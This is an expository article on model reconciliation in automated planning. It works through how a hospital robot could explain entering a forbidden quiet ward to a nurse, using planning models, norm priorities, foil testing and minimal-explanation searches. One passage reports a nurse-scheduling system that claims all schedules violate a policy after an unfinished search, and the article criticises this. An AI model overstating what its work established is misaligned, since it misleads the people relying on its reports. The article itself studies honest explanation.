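# Explaining a robot's norm violation to someone who believes it could have been avoided

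## The disagreement and the ideas needed to describe it

Model reconciliation is a method for explaining the behaviour of a robot, or any other system that plans its actions, to a person whose understanding of the situation differs from the one the system used to plan. The robot identifies the differences that make its plan look wrong to the person and corrects the person's understanding of them. Researchers in automated planning, the branch of artificial intelligence concerned with finding sequences of actions that reach a goal, introduced the method in 2017, mainly to explain plans that look inefficient. The complaint is harsher when a robot has broken a rule and a witness believes it could have avoided doing so.

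### A delivery through the quiet ward

A hospital robot must deliver medicine to a patient. The hospital also expects it to follow a rule, or norm, against entering the quiet ward. Four routes lead to the patient. The corridor has a penalty of 3, the quiet ward 4, the lift 5 and the courtyard 6, in units that could stand for minutes. Violating the norm adds 100 to the penalty. The robot goes through the quiet ward, where a nurse sees it and objects.

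The nurse and the robot agree about the goal, the costs, the norm and how much a violation weighs. They disagree about five facts:

| Model difference | The nurse believes | The robot believes |
|---|---|---|
| Corridor | open | blocked |
| Lift | works | out of order |
| Courtyard gate | locked | open |
| Way through the courtyard | has a ramp | has only steps |
| Storeroom light | on | off |

Both know the robot runs on wheels, so it can cross the courtyard only if the gate is open and a ramp is in place. Both rule out the courtyard, the nurse because they believe the gate is locked and the robot because it believes there are steps. The nurse believes the corridor (3) and the lift (5) are both usable, while the robot believes neither is. Both put the ward at 4 + 100 = 104. The nurse can therefore point to two violation-free plans, meaning plans that reach the goal without violating the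 norm, while the robot has none and is left with the ward. The storeroom light doesn't affect any route.

A robot's "belief" here is just an entry in the data it plans from, and the entry may be false. The table does not show who is right about the lift.

### What a planner works with

A planning model describes a task in a form that a program can search. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati, 2024), a book on planning for robots that people have to understand, defines the model as M = ⟨F, A, I, G, C⟩. F is the set of facts that can be true or false, such as "the lift works" or "the robot is at the pharmacy". A is the set of actions. I lists the facts that are true at the start, and every unlisted fact counts as false. G is the goal, a list of facts that must be true at the end, such as "the medicine is with the patient". Facts not listed in G can be either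 true or false at the end. C gives each action a cost.

Every action has preconditions, which are facts that must hold before the robot can carry it out, and effects, which are the facts it makes true or false. Taking the lift requires that the robot is at the pharmacy and that the lift works. If either is false, the action is unavailable. After the robot takes the lift, "the robot is at the patient's room" is true and "the robot is at the pharmacy" is false. An action a turns a state s into (s ∖ dels(a)) ∪ adds(a), where dels(a) is the set of facts the action makes false and adds(a) is the set it makes true.

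A plan is a sequence of actions in which each action is possible when its turn comes and the goal is satisfied at the end. Its cost is the sum of its actions' costs, and it is optimal if no other plan costs less. In the hospital, each route can count as a single action, so a plan's cost is the cost of its route plus any penalty.

Leaving the medicine undelivered is not a plan, because it does not achieve the goal. A nurse who thought the medicine could wait until the lift engineer had visited would be disputing the goal. Two models can also differ in their actions or costs, but in this example all five differences are in the starting situation. This keeps the arithmetic simple, and people's and robots' models often differ in this way.

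### Norms as penalties and norms as priorities

None of the five parts of a planning model is a norm, so a designer has to add norms some other way, such as by penalizing violations. Keyder and Geffner (2014) proved in *Soft Goals Can Be Compiled Away* that a planner can handle such penalties without being modified. Their construction adds a compulsory final step to the plan, which costs nothing if the desired condition holds and otherwise costs as much as the penalty. The lowest-cost plan for the rewritten problem then corresponds to the best plan for the original one. Their penalties depend on the state in which a plan ends, so the model would need a fact like "the robot has been in the ward" that becomes true on entry and that no later action erases. With one norm and four routes, a designer can skip this construction and set the cost of the ward route to 104.

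That result is important because most of the technical research on model reconciliation deals with plan cost and contains no norms. Once a violation adds 100 to a plan's cost, theorems about lowest-cost plans apply to norms too. Findings about how people react to explanations do not carry over so easily, since a person may react quite differently to a broken rule than to a long detour.

In *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains*, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017) assigned weights to the norms of a simulated vacuum-cleaning robot that cannot always obey all of them at once. Keeping the rooms clean has a weight of 1, not talking to people who are speaking has 5, avoiding damage to the robot has 200, and keeping people from injury has 40,000. The robot may suspend a norm for a while, but it incurs a penalty proportional to the norm's weight. The weights are spaced this widely so that summing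 the penalties ranks the norms, as Kasenberg and Scheutz more or less acknowledge when they describe the weights as imposing an order of preference.

The alternative is to use the ranking directly. The planner compares two plans on the most important rule first and considers the next rule only to break a tie, much as a dictionary orders words by their first letter and then by their second. This is called strict, or lexicographic, priority. *Minimum-violation LTL Planning with Conflicting Specifications* (2013) is an early treatment, which uses the example of a robot car that ranks avoiding collisions above staying in its lane. Designers can also give each rule both a weight and a priority, as in *Generating Justifications for Norm-Related Agent Decisions* by Kasenberg, Roque and colleagues (2019). Rules of equal priority then trade off against each other by weight, but no amount of compliance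 with a lower-priority rule can make up for breaking a higher-priority one.

In the hospital, the two approaches agree. If we write each route as a pair, with violations first and ordinary cost second, the ward is (1, 4) and a working lift is (0, 5). The lift is better under strict priority because 0 is less than 1, and under the penalty because 5 is less than 104.

On a different map, the robot's optimal plan could include a violation it could have avoided. Suppose the only violation-free route were a drive around the grounds with a cost of 110. A robot with a penalty of 100 for violating the norm would go through the ward, while a robot that gave the norm strict priority would drive around. So "this was my best plan" can safely replace "I could not have avoided this" only if the penalty outweighs the extra cost of any available detour. On the original map, the highest route cost is 6, so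 a penalty of 100 is large enough.

Such a penalty can't always reproduce a strict ranking of rules. In *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic*, a study of automated driving, Halder, Kiltz and colleagues (2026) point out that equivalent weights exist only in special cases. One is when a plan can only keep or break each rule, as with the quiet-ward norm. Where violations come in degrees (half a metre over the lane marking, or two), Halder and colleagues round them to a finite number of levels, so that a single number can again encode the ranking. They also regard weights as hard to tune and easy to misread, which is some reason for caution when a robot's defence relies on one.

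### Two models, and an estimate of one of them

The robot's model is everything the robot believes about the starting situation, its actions, its goal and the costs. The human's model is what the nurse believes about those same things. It is a model of the robot's task, separate from any model the nurse uses to plan a shift. Sreedharan and colleagues stress that it is a model of expectation, and that the robot may be unable to execute the plans it contains. In the nurse's model, the best plan is to take the corridor, at a cost of 3. If the robot is right that the corridor is obstructed, a robot following that plan would stop at the obstruction.

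The robot cannot inspect the nurse's model. It has at most an estimate of that model on which to base its explanation. If the estimate is wrong, the robot may correct a belief the nurse never held and fail to address the one that caused the objection.

According to Sreedharan and colleagues, people ask for explanations when someone's behaviour does not fit their model of that person. Good behaviour can be puzzling too, such as a toddler making an excellent chess move. So a robot can plan impeccably and still owe the nurse an explanation. People are somewhat less likely to question those they trust.

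A robot can also deal with a mismatch by doing what the person expects, which makes explanation unnecessary. Planning researchers call such behaviour explicable. The hospital robot cannot do this because it cannot use the routes the nurse expects, so it has to try to change the nurse's model instead. A set of corrections offered for that purpose is called a model update.

### The objection to soliloquy

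The idea of explaining a plan this way comes from Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017), in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*. They criticized earlier work in which a planner explained its decisions in terms of its own model and its designers assumed this would help the listener. They called such explanations soliloquy. Soliloquy can help an expert who is debugging the system and knows how it works internally, but they argued that it is wholly inadequate for anyone whose model differs from the robot's, because it takes for granted the facts in dispute.

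Chakraborti and colleagues use the example of a Fetch, a wheeled robot with one arm, which has to tuck in the arm and lower its torso before it moves or it may topple over. To carry a block across a room, it picks the block up, tucks its arm, moves and puts the block down. A person who does not know about the balance problem expects the same plan without the tuck, so the robot seems to be wasting a step. The robot needs to make only one correction to the person's model, which is that moving requires a tucked arm. The corrected model allows no shorter plan than the robot's. The robot leaves out other differences, such as the fact that tucking the arm also lowers the torso, because the plan makes sense without them. This preference for small corrections is central to the method, and Chakraborti and colleagues define it formally and provide search algorithms for it.

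The paper includes no norms, but two of its simplifications matter for them. The first is that the robot has the person's full model, written in the same planning language as its own. The second is that success is measured by plan cost, so the robot's plan must be optimal in the person's model after the update.

The idea does not depend on the cost criterion, however. The survey *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) states the aim more generally as bringing the two models to the point where both sides agree on some property of the decision. That property can be optimality, or it can be that every plan that reaches the goal violates a norm, though using the latter extends the method beyond the problems its inventors tested it on.

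Both simplifications persist. Besch, Mai and colleagues (2026), in *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics*, still describe the field as often focusing on the optimality of plans and as assuming a known human model. They consider that assumption unrealistic for robots that assist people at home, since users won't write out their beliefs for the robot. *Causal-based approaches to explain and learn from self-extension* (2026), a review, repeats the complaint about soliloquy with regard to users without technical expertise.

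### "You could have avoided it"

The person watching the Fetch robot thinks its plan is one step too long. This complaint is about degree, and the robot could easily concede it. The nurse claims that a plan without violations existed and the robot did not follow it.

The difference shows up if one removes the norm from the hospital. The ward then costs 4, the nurse thinks the corridor would have cost 3, and the quarrel is over a single unit. Telling the nurse that the corridor is blocked ends it, because 4 is less than the 5 for the lift. Put the norm back and the same correction achieves very little. The nurse answers that the robot should have taken the lift, and the charge is exactly as serious as before. It makes no difference that the lift is dearer than the corridor, or that the ward is the shorter way. Any one violation-free plan in the nurse's model is enough to sustain the charge,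 so an adequate answer has to deal with all of them. (Avoidability also matters to how people apportion blame, which is a question for psychology.)

Research on robots that justify their actions by their norms has mostly approached this disagreement from the robot's side. The 2019 paper on justifications by Kasenberg and colleagues describes a robot shopping for a pair of glasses and a watch, with enough money for only one. The robot has a rule to leave the shop with both items and a stronger rule against stealing. Asked why it did not buy both, the robot answers that it couldn't. Asked why it did not leave with both, it answers that it could have, but only by breaking a more important rule. These are the right kinds of answer to a charge of avoidable wrongdoing. But the robot derives them from its own model of how the shop works, which Kasenberg and colleagues assume is correct, and the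 questioner has no competing account of the facts.

In the hospital example, the first answer becomes "it was impossible to deliver the medicine without entering the ward". This is true in the robot's model, but a nurse who believes the lift is running will think it is false, and the answer includes no fact that might change the nurse's mind.

A companion paper, *Engaging in Dialogue about an Agent's Norms and Behaviors* by Kasenberg, Roque and colleagues (2019), partly closes this gap. Its robot lets the user add norms, remove them, or ask what the robot would have done under a different set. Kasenberg and colleagues describe this as a step toward two-way model reconciliation, and it is an early link between norms and the method of Chakraborti and colleagues. The user can correct the system's list of rules, but not its information about the state of the lift.

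In *Understanding a Robot's Guiding Ethical Principles via Automatically Generated Explanations*, Krarup, Lindner and colleagues (2022) hold that when a plan violates norms, explaining the ethical principles behind it is crucial. Their system takes questions of the form "why A rather than B?", makes a plan that includes B, and compares it ethically with the original, all within one planning model. This suits someone who wonders what the robot values, but the nurse already knows its values and shares them. Asked "why the ward rather than the lift?", such a system would search the robot's model for a plan that uses the lift and find none, because the lift is out of order in that model, which is what the nurse needs to be told.

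## Finding out what the disagreement is about

When the nurse asks "why not the lift?", either the nurse or the robot may have old information about the lift. The lift may also have been running all along, and the robot may have planned badly. Or the two may agree about the lift but disagree about which rules matter. Each case calls for a different answer, so the robot first has to work out which one applies. It can do this by taking the plan the nurse has in mind, which planning researchers call the foil, and testing it in both its own model and the nurse's.

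### Testing the foil

To test a plan, a program starts from a model's initial facts and applies the plan's actions in order, checking that the plan is valid and, for present purposes, that it violates no norm. Most of the software needed for this exists. *Explainable Planning* (Fox, Long and Magazzeni, 2017) suggests using VAL, a plan validator that can report which precondition failed. Sreedharan and colleagues run the foil in a simulator, where it either reaches an invalid state or costs more than the robot's plan. Neither work is about norms, but if each violation adds a penalty to a plan's cost, comparing costs will take violations into account.

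People usually have some kind of foil, or alternative, in mind. In *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions*, Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2021) showed 15 people plans from three scenarios and collected 168 questions. Of these, 151 were about why the plan did one thing rather than another. The study dealt with planning choices in general, so someone who has just watched a robot break a rule may ask different kinds of questions.

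But the foil is often vague. In the most common type of question, with 75 instances, people asked why an action was in the plan at all, without suggesting a replacement. The nurse might ask "why did you go through the ward?", and the foil would then be every route that avoids the ward. To test it, the robot has to search the human's model for plans without a violation, and it will find the corridor and the lift.

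The test can also go wrong if the robot translates the question carelessly. Fox and colleagues propose forcing the person's suggested action into the plan and letting the planner continue from there, but they warn that the planner may undo the action and return to its original plan. On a more detailed map than the four-route one, a robot told to include the lift could ride it up, ride it back down and go through the ward. That plan uses the lift but still violates the norm. The nurse means "take the lift and stay out of the ward", so the robot should test that.

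### Four results and what they mean

| Result of the test | Source of the disagreement | What the robot should do |
|---|---|---|
| The foil is violation-free in the human's model but not in the robot's | The two models contain different facts | Correct the facts, or accept a correction |
| The foil is violation-free in both models | The robot planned badly | Admit it |
| The foil fails even in the human's model | The person has overlooked a consequence | Point out the consequence |
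| The result changes with whose norms or priorities the test applies | The two disagree about the norms | State the norm or ranking it used |

Model reconciliation was designed for differences of fact, and researchers often assume that the disagreement is of this kind. *RADAR-X* (2020), for example, describes a planning assistant that accepts part of an alternative plan from its user, and considers only cases where the mismatch comes from differing models. If the disagreement is factual, the robot still has to establish separately who is right about the lift.

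The other possibilities are easier to see in a formula adapted from Krarup and colleagues. Let P be someone's planning ability, treated as a function that takes a model M and returns a plan, or nothing if the search fails. The robot and the human disagree when

P_R(M_R) ≠ P_H(M_H).

A person and a robot can disagree about whether a violation was avoidable because their models differ, because their planning abilities differ, or both. *Expectation-Aware Planning* (2019) also separates missing knowledge from limited reasoning, and notes that work on model reconciliation has mostly dealt with missing knowledge.

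**The robot planned badly.** Planners are supposed to return the best plan, but Krarup and colleagues point out that they commonly return one that is only valid, partly because time and memory are limited. If the hospital robot's data had listed the lift as working, the lift would have cost 5 and the ward 104, and no correction to the nurse's model could have justified choosing the ward. Krarup and colleagues recognise that a user who asks about an alternative may get back a better plan than the original, which confirms the user's suspicion.

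A foil can pass the test in both models even when the robot made no planning error. On the map where the only violation-free route was a drive costing 110, the drive would pass, but the robot with a penalty of 100 planned correctly when it chose the ward. The nurse and the robot disagree there about how much weight the norm should have. Before the robot admits to a planning error, it should therefore compare the foil with its own plan by the criterion it used to choose that plan.

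**The person has overlooked a consequence.** *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable Automated Planning & Decision Making* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati, 2020) calls the remedy inference reconciliation. The person already has the relevant facts and needs help drawing a conclusion from them. This works only if the conclusion follows from facts that both the person and the robot accept. Suppose the nurse asks "why not the courtyard?", forgetting for a moment that they believe the gate is locked. Reminding them about the gate would show that the route fails in their own model, but the robot believes the gate is open and can't honestly give that reminder. The robot's own reason is that the route has steps. The nurse thinks there is a ramp, so the robot has to correct that belief instead.

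The foil can also fail in the human's model but succeed in the robot's. If the robot had believed there was a ramp, the nurse's absent-minded question would have exposed a planning error. The robot should admit the error, however the nurse came to ask about the courtyard.

**The two disagree about the norms.** Suppose the lift works in both models, but the robot also has a norm reserving the lift for patients, which it ranks above the quiet-ward norm. The nurse thinks quiet matters more. They could agree on every fact about the building and still disagree about what the robot should have done. To detect this, the robot can test the foil in both models with its own norms and priorities, then repeat the test with the nurse's.

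Research on argumentation supports treating such cases separately. *Computational Representation of Practical Argument* (Atkinson, Bench-Capon and McBurney, 2006) lists sixteen ways to attack a proposed action, and treats justifying a past action in the same way as choosing a future one. Four of the attacks are disputes about what is true, seven are about what is best, and five are about representation, meaning the language and logic in use. A dispute about representation could arise if a nurse means the service lift but the robot's data covers only the passenger lift.

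Under this scheme, "you could have taken the lift" counts as a dispute about what is best, because it proposes an alternative action. But the robot's reply, that the lift is out of order, is about what is true. The wording of a complaint is therefore a poor guide to its source, which is a good reason to run the test instead of sorting questions by their form. Atkinson and colleagues recommend resolving disputes about facts and representation before disputes about choices. For facts, they suggest an agreed investigation or an appeal to someone with authority on the matter, who in the hospital could be the lift engineer.

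Nobody can settle a disagreement about priorities the way the engineer can settle one about facts, unless both parties accept that somebody else, such as the hospital's management, is entitled to set the priorities. In *Value-based Argumentation*, Atkinson and Bench-Capon note that there is only one actual world, so a question of fact has a right answer that complete information should reveal. Fully informed and perfectly rational people can still rank their values differently. The robot can only state its ranking and show that its plan was the best one under that ranking. Fox and colleagues accept such an answer as a valid explanation when the two sides are judging plans by different measures, but it may well not persuade the nurse.

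All of this requires the human's model, but the robot has only an estimate of it. Krarup and colleagues avoid the problem by testing foils in the planner's model alone, which is enough to reveal a planning error. If the foil fails, however, the robot cannot tell whether the nurse has different facts or has overlooked something. Besch and colleagues try to use a language model to predict, from the person's question, how their picture of the world differs from the robot's data.

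### Explaining plans made under ranked rules

*Generating Explanations for Temporal Logic Planner Decisions* (Kasenberg, Thielstrom and Scheutz, 2020) presents an algorithm for answering "why?" questions about a robot that plans with norms. The robot's rules are written in linear temporal logic, a formal language for describing how things unfold over time. In it, F means "now or at some later point" and G means "now and at every later point".

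In the simplest version of their example, the owner sends a robot to a shop to fetch one item. It has two rules:

- F(leftStore ∧ holding): leave the store holding the item.
- G¬(leftStore ∧ holding ∧ ¬bought): never leave the store holding an item that you have not bought.

The rule against shoplifting has strict priority over the errand, so the robot picks up the item and buys it if it has enough money, and otherwise leaves without it.

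The errand here is a rule the robot can break, whereas the hospital robot's delivery is a fixed goal. If the hospital robot's designers had made the delivery a rule and ranked it below the quiet-ward norm, that robot would have stayed out of the ward and left the patient without medicine.

Suppose the robot comes back empty-handed and its owner asks why it did not leave the store with the item. The algorithm treats this as a question of the form "why ψ?", where ψ is a statement about the robot's behaviour as a whole. In this case ψ is G¬(leftStore ∧ holding), "you were never out of the store with the item". The algorithm then proceeds as follows:

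1. Check whether ψ is true of what the robot did. If it is false, the question rests on a false premise, and the robot answers by pointing this out.
2. Ignore all the rules and look for any possible course of action that would make ψ false. If there isn't one, the robot answers that the alternative was impossible.
3. If there is one, add "make ψ false" to the robot's rules, give it a higher priority than any of the others, and plan again. Then compare the rules that the new plan breaks with the rules that the robot actually broke.

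The empty-handed robot never left the store with the item, so the premise is true. Leaving with the item was physically possible, so the algorithm makes a new plan, which is to pick up the item and walk out. This plan breaks the rule against shoplifting, whereas the robot's actual behaviour broke only the lower-ranked rule about the errand. The robot can therefore answer that it could have left with the item, but only by violating a more important rule.

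The algorithm also finds the smallest set of facts that proves each violation. For the shoplifting plan, the set has three facts about the moment after the second action: the robot has left the store, is holding the item, and has not bought it.

Planning again in step 3 treats the person's alternative fairly, because the robot compares its behaviour with the version of that alternative that best satisfies its rules. In the shop with the glasses and the watch, the robot buys the glasses. When asked how it could have left with both, it describes buying the watch and stealing the glasses rather than stealing both, because each stolen item counts as a separate violation.

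The same shop provides an example of a false premise. Asked why it didn't buy anything, the robot answers that it bought the glasses. In their 2019 paper on justifications, Kasenberg and colleagues include a case where the alternative is equally good. Asked why it bought the glasses, the robot concedes that it could have avoided doing so without breaking a more important rule, by buying the watch. (People who read such dialogues found them more intelligible than those of two simpler systems, though all three systems used the same explanation algorithm.)

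Merhout and Inclezan (2026) use much the same method for hospital rotas in *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents*. Their newer system schedules nurses under twenty policies, with a penalty for violating each. If a user asks why a nurse called Zelda has a certain Saturday off, the program forbids that day off, computes a new schedule and lists the policies it breaks, in this case Zelda's preference for having Saturdays off.

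Their other example shows how easily such a system can overstate what it has found. A user asks why a nurse called Howard is not on the day shift on a particular date. The program puts him on that shift and searches for the best schedule, but it stops before the search is complete, after five seconds without a new result, and uses the latest schedule it has. That schedule violates another nurse's shift preference. The explanation still begins with the claim that all possible schedules would violate some policy, which an unfinished search cannot establish. A note at the end adds only that other schedules might violate different policies. In a survey of 12 people, 5 wanted more information about Howard's case, compared with 3 for Zelda's. A robot accused of an avoidable violation needs to be especially careful about such claims, because the dispute is about whether a violation-free plan exists.

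### When the answer is "it was impossible"

The algorithm of Kasenberg, Thielstrom and Scheutz works well for a person who wonders how the robot ranks its rules. However, it cannot produce the decision table's answer "I planned badly", because it assumes that the robot behaved optimally. The 2019 paper states that the robot does not consider the possibility that the alternative was better. This would be fairly easy to change, since step 3 already compares the two courses of action and could report that the alternative was better.

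Impossibility is a harder problem. When the algorithm finds that the alternative was impossible, it labels it as such and leaves the three slots for evidence empty. Kasenberg and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the algorithm does not attempt to identify what in the environment makes the alternative impossible. In the slides for their conference talk, they list explicit causal models as future work and note that the impossible case needs them most.

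According to Fox and colleagues, if an action is unavailable because one of its preconditions is false, the robot can simply name that precondition. Explaining why an available action could never have led to the goal is much harder, because the proof may be an exhaustive search that nobody would want to read.

*Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (2026) describes a system that identifies sets of conflicting goals when no plan can satisfy everything the user has asked for. It can also suggest which goals to give up. For the hospital robot, the conflict would be between delivering the medicine and staying out of the ward. This explanation is more informative than "it was impossible", but a nurse who thinks the lift is running will deny that the goals conflict.

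The answer about more important rules has the same weakness. Suppose the designers had made the delivery a rule and ranked it above the quiet-ward norm. If asked why it entered the ward, the robot would answer that it could have stayed out, but only by breaking a more important rule. The nurse believes the robot could have kept both rules by taking the lift, so has no reason to accept this answer.

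As in their 2019 work, Kasenberg and colleagues assumed in 2020 that the robot fully understands its environment. They acknowledged that the algorithm also relies on fixed assumptions about what the listener knows. They suggested that dialogue could eventually support two-way model reconciliation, in which the robot's model can be corrected as well as the human's, but left this to future work.

### Why not the lift?

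If the nurse asked the hospital robot why it did not take the lift, the robot would get as far as step 2 of the algorithm. It is true that the robot never took the lift, and its model contains no course of action in which it does. The robot would answer "it was impossible for me to take the lift", which merely contradicts the nurse.

Testing the foil in both models gives a more useful result. In the human's model, the robot is at the pharmacy and the lift works, so the foil delivers the medicine at a cost of 5 and keeps the robot out of the ward. In the robot's model, the foil fails at its only action because the precondition "the lift works" is false. Both sides accept the quiet-ward norm and give it the same weight, so repeating the test with the nurse's norms changes nothing. The failed precondition therefore shows that they disagree about a fact, namely whether the lift works.

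The robot can therefore answer that the lift is out of order. The nurse can check this and object if they rode in the lift ten minutes ago. If the nurse accepts the answer, taking the lift is no longer a violation-free plan in their model, but taking the corridor still is, at a cost of 3.

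## Computing the smallest correction that removes the violation-free plan

Sreedharan, Chakraborti and Kambhampati (2021), in *Foundations of Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, distinguish two questions about a plan. Answering "Why not that plan?" requires a corrected model in which the robot's plan works and costs less than the one alternative, while answering "Why this plan?" requires one in which no plan costs less than the robot's. The nurse asked the first question, about the lift, but responding to the claim that the violation was avoidable requires an answer to the second.

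The robot has five corrections to choose from, which gives 2⁵ = 32 possible explanations, from silence to a list of all five. The methods below pick the smallest explanation that removes the violation-free plan from the nurse's model. They assume that the robot's estimate of that model is accurate.

### The problem stated formally

Chakraborti and colleagues first turn each model into a list of items. An item can be a fact that is true at the start, a fact in the goal, a precondition of an action, a fact that an action makes true or false, or the cost of an action. If Γ(M) is the list for a model M, the model differences are the items that appear on one list and not on the other:

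D = Γ(M_H) Δ Γ(M_R).

An unlisted fact counts as false, so each of the five differences in the hospital example is a fact that appears on only one list. Four are only on the nurse's list: the corridor is open, the lift works, the courtyard has a ramp, and the storeroom light is on. The fifth, that the gate is open, is only on the robot's.

A correction either adds one item from the robot's model to the human's or deletes one item from the human's model that isn't in the robot's, so each correction brings the human's model one step closer to the robot's. This restriction stops the robot from making up a convenient fact, though it can still pass on its own mistakes.

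Let E be a set of corrections taken from D, and let M_H + E be the human's model after those corrections. Given a plan π that is optimal in the robot's model, E is a complete explanation if

C(π, M_H + E) = C*(M_H + E).

The left side is the cost of the robot's plan in the corrected model, which is infinite if the plan doesn't work there. The right side is the lowest cost of any plan in that model. In 2017, Chakraborti and colleagues also counted as an explanation any update that only narrowed the gap between the two sides. Telling the nurse only that the corridor is blocked would meet this looser standard, because it reduces the gap from 104 − 3 = 101 to 104 − 5 = 99, but the nurse would still have just as much reason to complain.

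Showing that the robot's plan could work isn't enough either. Suppose the nurse had also believed the ward doors were locked. Telling them the doors were open would make the ward route possible in their model, but the corridor and the lift would still be better.

The condition assumes that the person can find the best plan in a model as reliably as a planner can. Sreedharan and colleagues suggest relaxing this by accepting the robot's plan if its cost is within some tolerance of the best plan's. A tolerance works well for complaints about a plan's length. With a tolerance of 5 and no norm, the ward (cost 4) is close enough to the corridor (cost 3) that the robot need not explain anything. The norm's penalty widens the gap to 101, which exceeds the tolerance, so the robot still has to explain.

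Costs are also among the items the method can correct, which causes a problem when a norm is represented as a penalty. Suppose the only violation-free route on the map is a drive costing 110, and the robot sets the penalty at 100 while the nurse sets it at 1,000. The ward then costs 104 in the robot's model and 1,004 in the nurse's. The method would return one correction, "violating the norm costs 100", and classify it as a complete explanation. But this correction presents the robot's priorities as a fact about the hospital. A designer who applies the method to norms should exclude penalties from the correctable items and treat such cases as disagreements about norms.

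### Solving the hospital example

Chakraborti and colleagues did not apply their method to norms. The penalty of 100 on the ward route is an addition to it. The next table compares the results with and without the penalty.

| Corrections the nurse accepts | Violation-free plans left | Best plan, counting length only | Best plan with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Corridor (3), lift (5) | Corridor (3) | Corridor (3) |
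| Corridor blocked | Lift (5) | Ward (4) | Lift (5) |
| Lift out of order | Corridor (3) | Corridor (3) | Corridor (3) |
| Corridor blocked, lift out of order | None | Ward (4) | Ward (104) |
| Corridor blocked, lift out of order, gate open | Courtyard (6) | Ward (4) | Courtyard (6) |
| Corridor blocked, lift out of order, courtyard has only steps | None | Ward (4) | Ward (104) |
| All five | None | Ward (4) | Ward (104) |

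If only length matters, "the corridor is blocked" is a complete explanation, even though the lift is still a violation-free plan.

With the penalty, the robot must also correct the nurse's belief about the lift. Neither the empty set nor any of the five single corrections works. Of the 10 possible pairs, only correcting the beliefs about the corridor and the lift together works, because every other pair leaves the corridor or the lift available.

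The pair works only because the nurse mistakenly believes that the courtyard gate is locked and so rules out that route. The robot knows the gate is open. If a porter later mentions this, the nurse will still think there is a ramp, so the courtyard will become a violation-free plan with a cost of 6, and the robot's explanation will fail even though everything in it was true. The robot can prevent this by also telling the nurse that the way through the courtyard has only steps. After those three corrections, no further fact from the robot's model can make the violation seem avoidable again, and the nurse can go on believing that the gate is locked and the storeroom light is on.

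Without the norm, the single correction about the corridor would have been just as durable, because the ward route has a lower cost (4) than the courtyard route (6).

### Four types of explanation

Chakraborti and colleagues define four types of explanation, two of which need no search.

| Type | What it contains | Always complete? | Stays complete as the person learns more? | In the hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
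| Model patch explanation | Every difference | Yes | Yes | All five corrections |
| Plan patch explanation | Differences in the actions of the robot's plan | No | No | Nothing |
| Minimally complete explanation | The smallest complete set | Yes | No | Corridor, lift |
| Minimally monotonic explanation | The smallest complete set that stays complete | Yes | Yes | Corridor, lift, steps |

A model patch explanation always works, but it can be very long, and in the hospital it includes the storeroom light. Sreedharan and colleagues treat the number of corrections as a first approximation of how hard an explanation is to understand. This measure is crude because a person may find some corrections much harder to understand than others. A designer who knows which corrections are difficult can weight each one by its difficulty, and the same search will then find the set with the lowest total weight.

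Many people would first try a plan patch explanation, in which the robot corrects anything the person has wrong about the actions it took. This may help someone who doubts that the plan could work. In the hospital, the list of corrections is empty because the robot and the nurse agree about every aspect of driving through the ward. They disagree about the routes the robot did not take. Charges of avoidable wrongdoing typically involve this kind of disagreement, so plan patch explanations are close to useless for norms.

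The last two types differ in whether later corrections can undo the explanation. E is monotonic if every set E′ with E ⊆ E′ ⊆ D is also complete. The Fetch robot's single correction, that moving requires a tucked arm, is minimally complete but not monotonic. If the person then learns that moving also requires a lowered torso, they will expect a separate action to lower it, because they don't know that tucking the arm also lowers the torso. The plan they had just accepted will then seem unworkable to them.

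Chakraborti and colleagues give a monotonic explanation with two items: tucking the arm lowers the torso, and moving requires a lowered torso. It leaves out the requirement for a tucked arm, so a minimally complete explanation isn't always part of a minimally monotonic one, though it is never larger. Either type can have ties, where any of several differences would have the same effect. The definitions don't rank these alternatives, although people may react to them differently.

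Leaving out true and relevant information is common outside robotics. Sreedharan and colleagues point to schools that teach Newton's physics before Einstein's, and to doctors who tell patients less than they tell colleagues. But they add that doctors often need their later explanations to be consistent with their earlier ones. A robot that meets the same nurse every day has a similar reason to prefer the three corrections to the two.

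### Searching from the nurse's model

To find a minimally complete explanation, Chakraborti and colleagues search through possible versions of the human's model, starting from the uncorrected one:

1. Take the smallest set of corrections not yet tried, beginning with the empty set, and apply it to the human's model.
2. Run a planner to find the lowest-cost plan in the corrected model.
3. If the robot's plan costs no more than that, stop and return the set.
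4. Otherwise, create new sets by adding each remaining correction to this one, and return to step 1.

The search tries every set of one size before moving to larger ones, so the first set that works is as small as possible. In the hospital, it would reject 6 sets and then try pairs until it found the right one, taking 7 to 16 planner runs in total.

A rule about relevance can cut this down. If some plan beats the robot's in the current model, the remaining corrections must include at least one that makes that plan worse or the robot's plan better. Corrections that affect neither plan can wait. (The published rule covers the costs, preconditions and effects of actions. In the hospital it has to cover the starting facts that those preconditions refer to as well.)

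In the nurse's uncorrected model, the best plan is the corridor, and the only relevant correction is that the corridor is blocked. With that correction made, the best plan is the lift, and the only relevant correction is that the lift is out of order. With both made, the best plan is the ward. A search that skips irrelevant corrections, such as the one about the storeroom light, needs 3 runs of the planner.

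### Searching from the robot's model

The search for a minimally monotonic explanation runs in the opposite direction. It starts from the robot's model and puts the nurse's mistakes back in, to find out how many of them the nurse can safely keep:

1. Start from the robot's model, where the robot's plan is optimal.
2. Put back one mistake and run the planner.
3. If another plan is now better than the robot's, record the mistake as harmful.
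4. Go on to combinations of two or more mistakes, skipping any that contain a set already recorded as harmful.
5. Take the largest harmless combination. The explanation consists of corrections to all the other mistakes.

In the hospital, an open corridor provides a route costing 3 and a working lift provides one costing 5, so both mistaken beliefs are harmful. Believing there is a ramp is also harmful, because the gate is open in the robot's model and a ramp would make the courtyard usable. Believing that the gate is locked or that the storeroom is lit is harmless, and so is believing both, which is the only pair left to try. The explanation therefore has to correct the beliefs about the corridor, the lift and the ramp. The search has tested 7 of the 32 models.

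Skipping is justified because a monotonic explanation must still hold after any leftover mistake is corrected. Leaving both the ramp and the locked gate uncorrected is harmless, since each hides the other's effect, but the nurse might learn about the gate first. The search has already recorded the ramp, so it rejects the pair without testing it.

### A shortcut that lets the lift through

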